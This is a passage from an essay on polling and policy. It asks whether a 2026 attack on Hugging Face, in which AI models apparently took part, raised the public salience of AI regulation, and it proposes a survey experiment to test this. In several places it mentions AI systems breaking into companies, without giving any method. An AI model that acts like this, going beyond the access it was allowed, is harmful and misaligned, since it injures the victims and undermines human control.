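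Better evidence will come from the text of laws and the record of how legislators wrote them. The strongest sign that the incidents mattered would be a statute with provisions that no earlier draft had, such as security standards for test environments, a duty to notify outside victims, or coverage of models that a company uses only internally. Testimony at hearings would also be evidence, particularly if witnesses from outside the AI safety field began to raise the subject. The incidents would seem to have mattered less if Congress enacted something close to the June draft, with an exemption for tests, or if state legislatures passed AI safety laws in 2027 at about the same rate as before the attack.

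Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce their bill if they want the next Congress to consider it, and the new text may or may not include Subramanyam's containment language.

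## What polls and survey experiments show

Nearly all polls on AI regulation show that voters want stricter rules, but similar polls predate the Hugging Face attack. Where pollsters asked the same question before and after the attack, answers hardly changed. The share of Americans who called technology the country's biggest problem rose from almost zero to about 1%.

### Support and salience

Pollsters measure support by describing a policy and asking people whether they favour it. Salience is how much a subject is on people's minds, whatever they think about it. The best-known American measure of salience is a question Gallup (2026) asks every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers, so people mention AI only if they think of it themselves.

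People can hold an alarming opinion about AI without treating it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and left AI off their list, so only about 2% expected extinction and listed AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, which is very close to the 6% among all voters, although rounding makes the 7% uncertain.

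The war with Iran shows that salience and opinion can move separately. Marquette Law School (2026) found that 24% of American adults called the war their most important issue in April 2026, though it had not been on the list of issues a few months earlier. By late July, only 10% did. Over the same period, opinion of the war worsened, and the share who thought the United States had achieved its goals fell from 21% to 12%.

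An event like the Hugging Face attack should affect the salience of AI much more than support for regulating it. People who already wanted rules for AI have no reason to change their answer when a model breaks into a company, but they do have a reason to think about the subject. If 89% of people favour a measure, support can rise by at most 11 points, while the share of voters who call AI the biggest issue, now 2%, could in principle rise much further. Support for drastic measures has more room to grow because fewer people favour them to begin with.

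In a discussion of Jain's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI more salient. Jain compared the situation with the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Jain said ending the right was unpopular beforehand, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

### Opinion before 21 July

The best baseline is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on two surveys of largely the same people. The University of Pennsylvania centre surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, finishing two days before OpenAI admitted its models' part in the attack. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a rise small enough to be due to chance. The share who had heard at least a moderate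 amount about AI went from 78% to 76%. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the two surveys, with no visible effect on either figure.

Opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose from 49% to 61%. No single dramatic event seems to explain the rise. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 72% of people who opposed a data centre in their community cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. The largest shift in AI opinion that year therefore probably came from slow, local problems, the kind that focusing events tend to draw attention away from.

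Quinnipiac also found that 65% opposed a local data centre, 16 points more than Annenberg found at about the same time. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed one, and 30% did. Competent pollsters can differ this much in the same month, so unless the wording matches, a difference between polls taken before and after an event is weak evidence that the event changed opinion.

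Support for an AI policy can depend a lot on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, which 8% chose. When the alternative was a ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. The institute also asked twice about banning a local data centre, describing the ban identically each time. The ban won 57% support when the other option was to build the centre with no rules specific to AI, but only 38% when the other option included safeguards.

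About a week later, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found even larger majorities among 1,690 adults. 89% supported requiring companies to publish safety-test results, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. The questions included no counterarguments, which probably raised the figures.

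AI was a low priority for voters throughout. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance early in the year, although it had risen more than any other issue. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, 2% called AI the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% put it second. The interviews took place from 9 to 13 July, the same days as the attack.

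### What people think of companies' motives

In June, Verasight asked people about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. 43% thought the companies had designed the rules mainly to benefit themselves, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% thought both motives counted equally. The remaining 33% were unsure. The poll took place three months before the heads of several companies called for a slowdown.

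Suspicion of the kind that critics of AI hype express is therefore common, but it does not seem to persuade people that AI is harmless. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must hold both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 60% distrust the leaders and also want their companies made to meet independent safety standards. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future took a similar position that month.

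Distrust extends to businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. In a yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by Semafor, only 27% of respondents trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Many people have no opinion on a particular dispute, even a serious one. Verasight's June survey began six days after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. It included a question on whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. Of respondents, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion, 30% trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more.

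### Opinion after the attack

On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. In the same poll, 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies should slow down.

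On 8 October the Associated Press published a survey run with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three quarters of Democrats thought development was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

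A single poll cannot show a change in opinion, even though these figures seem to reflect the effect of a frightening summer. In March, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about AI, and in September 38% were very concerned that it might threaten human survival, but these results cannot be compared because the questions were different. In Puck's July poll, 47% of likely voters disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, compared with 67% of adults in the Associated Press poll in October. However, Puck's respondents could say that they were unsure, and 22% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 61% disapproved, which removes most of the apparent rise.

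The table therefore includes only questions that one pollster asked in the same form more than once.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer | Was the attack in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Yes |
| Technology is the most important problem (Gallup's *Most Important Problem*) | Under 0.5%, July 2026 | 1%, August to October 2026 | Yes |
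| Government does too little to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 | No |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | No |
| Oppose new data centres nearby (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | No |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center (2026)) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | No |

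Only two of the six comparisons span the attack. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It then stayed level through the attack, the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google, and the executives' call for a slowdown. However, this question may be poorly suited to detecting an effect, because the break-in at Hugging Face did not affect most people's daily lives.

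Gallup's series is a better test because it measures salience and its July interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's statement. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so the figures are for "advancement of computers/technology". Fewer than 0.5% of respondents gave this answer in May, June and July, and 1% did in August, September and October. The rise is in the direction Birkland's theory predicts, and it lasted three months.

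The change is also tiny. Because of rounding, it could be as small as from four people in a thousand to five, or as large as from none to about 14. Somebody who fears losing a job to AI might also answer "unemployment", which would be counted separately, but even a generous allowance for such answers leaves AI far behind the war with Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found just before the November elections that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war.

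The attack competed with other news for attention. Marquette interviewed 1,076 adults from 22 to 29 July, starting the day after OpenAI's admission. The two subjects they had heard most about were the war (69% had heard a lot) and the football World Cup (67%). Marquette also asked which of ten issues mattered most to them, but AI was not on the list. Anyone most worried about a rogue AI agent had to choose something else, so a fixed list can miss a new concern.

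### A survey that was under way when the news broke

Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, and OpenAI's statement came on the 17th day of the 28-day survey. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% favoured strict regulation of AI because of its risks and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. The share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Most of the 20 months between those surveys came before the attack, so it can't explain much of the rise.

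Rutgers reports one set of figures for the whole four weeks. Anyone with the date of each interview could compare people who answered before 21 July with those who answered afterwards, as political scientists do when an event interrupts a survey. If the interviews were spread evenly, about 2,900 people answered before that date and 2,200 after, enough to detect a change of roughly four points. But the groups would not be perfectly comparable, because people who answer in the first week may differ from those who answer in the last. Rutgers also recruited its sample from online volunteers, not at random.

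The survey gives another reason for caution about flat figures, because opposite shifts in the two parties can leave the total unchanged. Overall, 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, about the same as in late 2024, but Democrats' confidence had fallen from 56% to 44% while Republicans' had risen from 45% to 56%. Quinnipiac's steady figure on harm might mask a smaller shift of this kind.

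### The experiment that would separate the causes

Even a well-timed poll cannot separate the effect of the Hugging Face attack from the effects of other events that summer, including Trump's claim that the alarm was a hoax. A survey experiment could, because researchers would randomly assign what each person read. They could test how people respond to reading about an incident and to reading a dismissal of it.

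A reasonable design would have four groups. The first would read an article on an unrelated subject, and the second would read an accurate account of an AI system breaking into a company. The third would read the same account followed by a comment from a critic who calls the story marketing, and the fourth would read it followed by a comment from an engineer who blames careless staff. The incident should be real but little known, such as one of the break-ins by Google's Gemini model, since many people have already made up their minds about Hugging Face. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers would come from what they had read.

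People who have just read about AI will mention it, so researchers measuring salience should ask Gallup's question again about two weeks later, in a survey that covers other subjects. This is feasible, as 93% of the people in Annenberg's first survey also answered the second, four months later. On policy, researchers should avoid proposals that nearly everybody already supports. The AI Policy Institute's choice between standards and a ban would work better, because opinion could move in either direction.

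To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in salience from 4% to 7% with the usual test of statistical significance, the researchers would need about 900 people in each group. To detect a rise in support from 68% to 73%, they would need about 1,300 in each group, or 5,200 across all four, which is about the size of the Rutgers survey.

If the critic's comment cancelled the effect of the incident, accusations of hype would be an effective way to contain an issue. If the engineer's comment increased support for rules, it would have worked as the claims of negligence did in the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Another group could read that the victim discovered the break-in, to test whether people believe victims more readily than they believe AI companies.

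The results would still need adjusting, because outside an experiment people choose whether to read the article. If, to use invented numbers, reading about an incident raises salience by six points, a third of adults read about it, and half the effect fades within a month, then salience across the whole population would be only one point higher after that month. A strong effect on readers could therefore be barely visible in Gallup's monthly figures.

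### What polls cannot show about officials

Polls measure public opinion, which is only one thing officials might respond to. Most Americans already thought in April 2025 that the government was doing too little about AI, but that support was not enough to get an AI safety law through Congress by December 2026. State attorneys general opened investigations and the White House extracted promises from companies while about 1% of Americans named technology as the country's main problem. Those measures therefore did not require high public salience, though a federal statute might. Birkland found something similar in natural disaster policy.

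Officials act on what they believe about voters, which can differ from what voters tell pollsters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which issues would matter most to voters in November. 6% put AI and data centres among the top three, compared with 93% for the cost of living. These aides judged the public fairly accurately. The question was about voters, so the answers do not show how much the aides themselves worried about AI or what they were telling the members they worked for.

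Politicians can also influence public opinion. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said after the spring survey that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". The reversal that Rutgers found is consistent with this, since Republicans' confidence in AI rose while a Republican president was promoting it. If voters take some of their opinions from their party's leaders, a poll taken after an incident reflects the leaders' reactions as well as the incident.

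Published polls are also used to influence policy. An advocacy group that publishes a figure of 78% support for mandatory standards is trying to persuade officials that the standards are popular. The figure may be accurate, but respondents were choosing between standards and no rules at all, while a member of Congress usually has to choose between particular bills with particular costs.

Hearings, draft bills and votes are more direct evidence of what officials do. Surveys of staff would also help. If Punchbowl repeated its question before the 2028 elections, the answers would show whether aides thought voters had begun to care about AI, but not whether that belief had changed anybody's vote.
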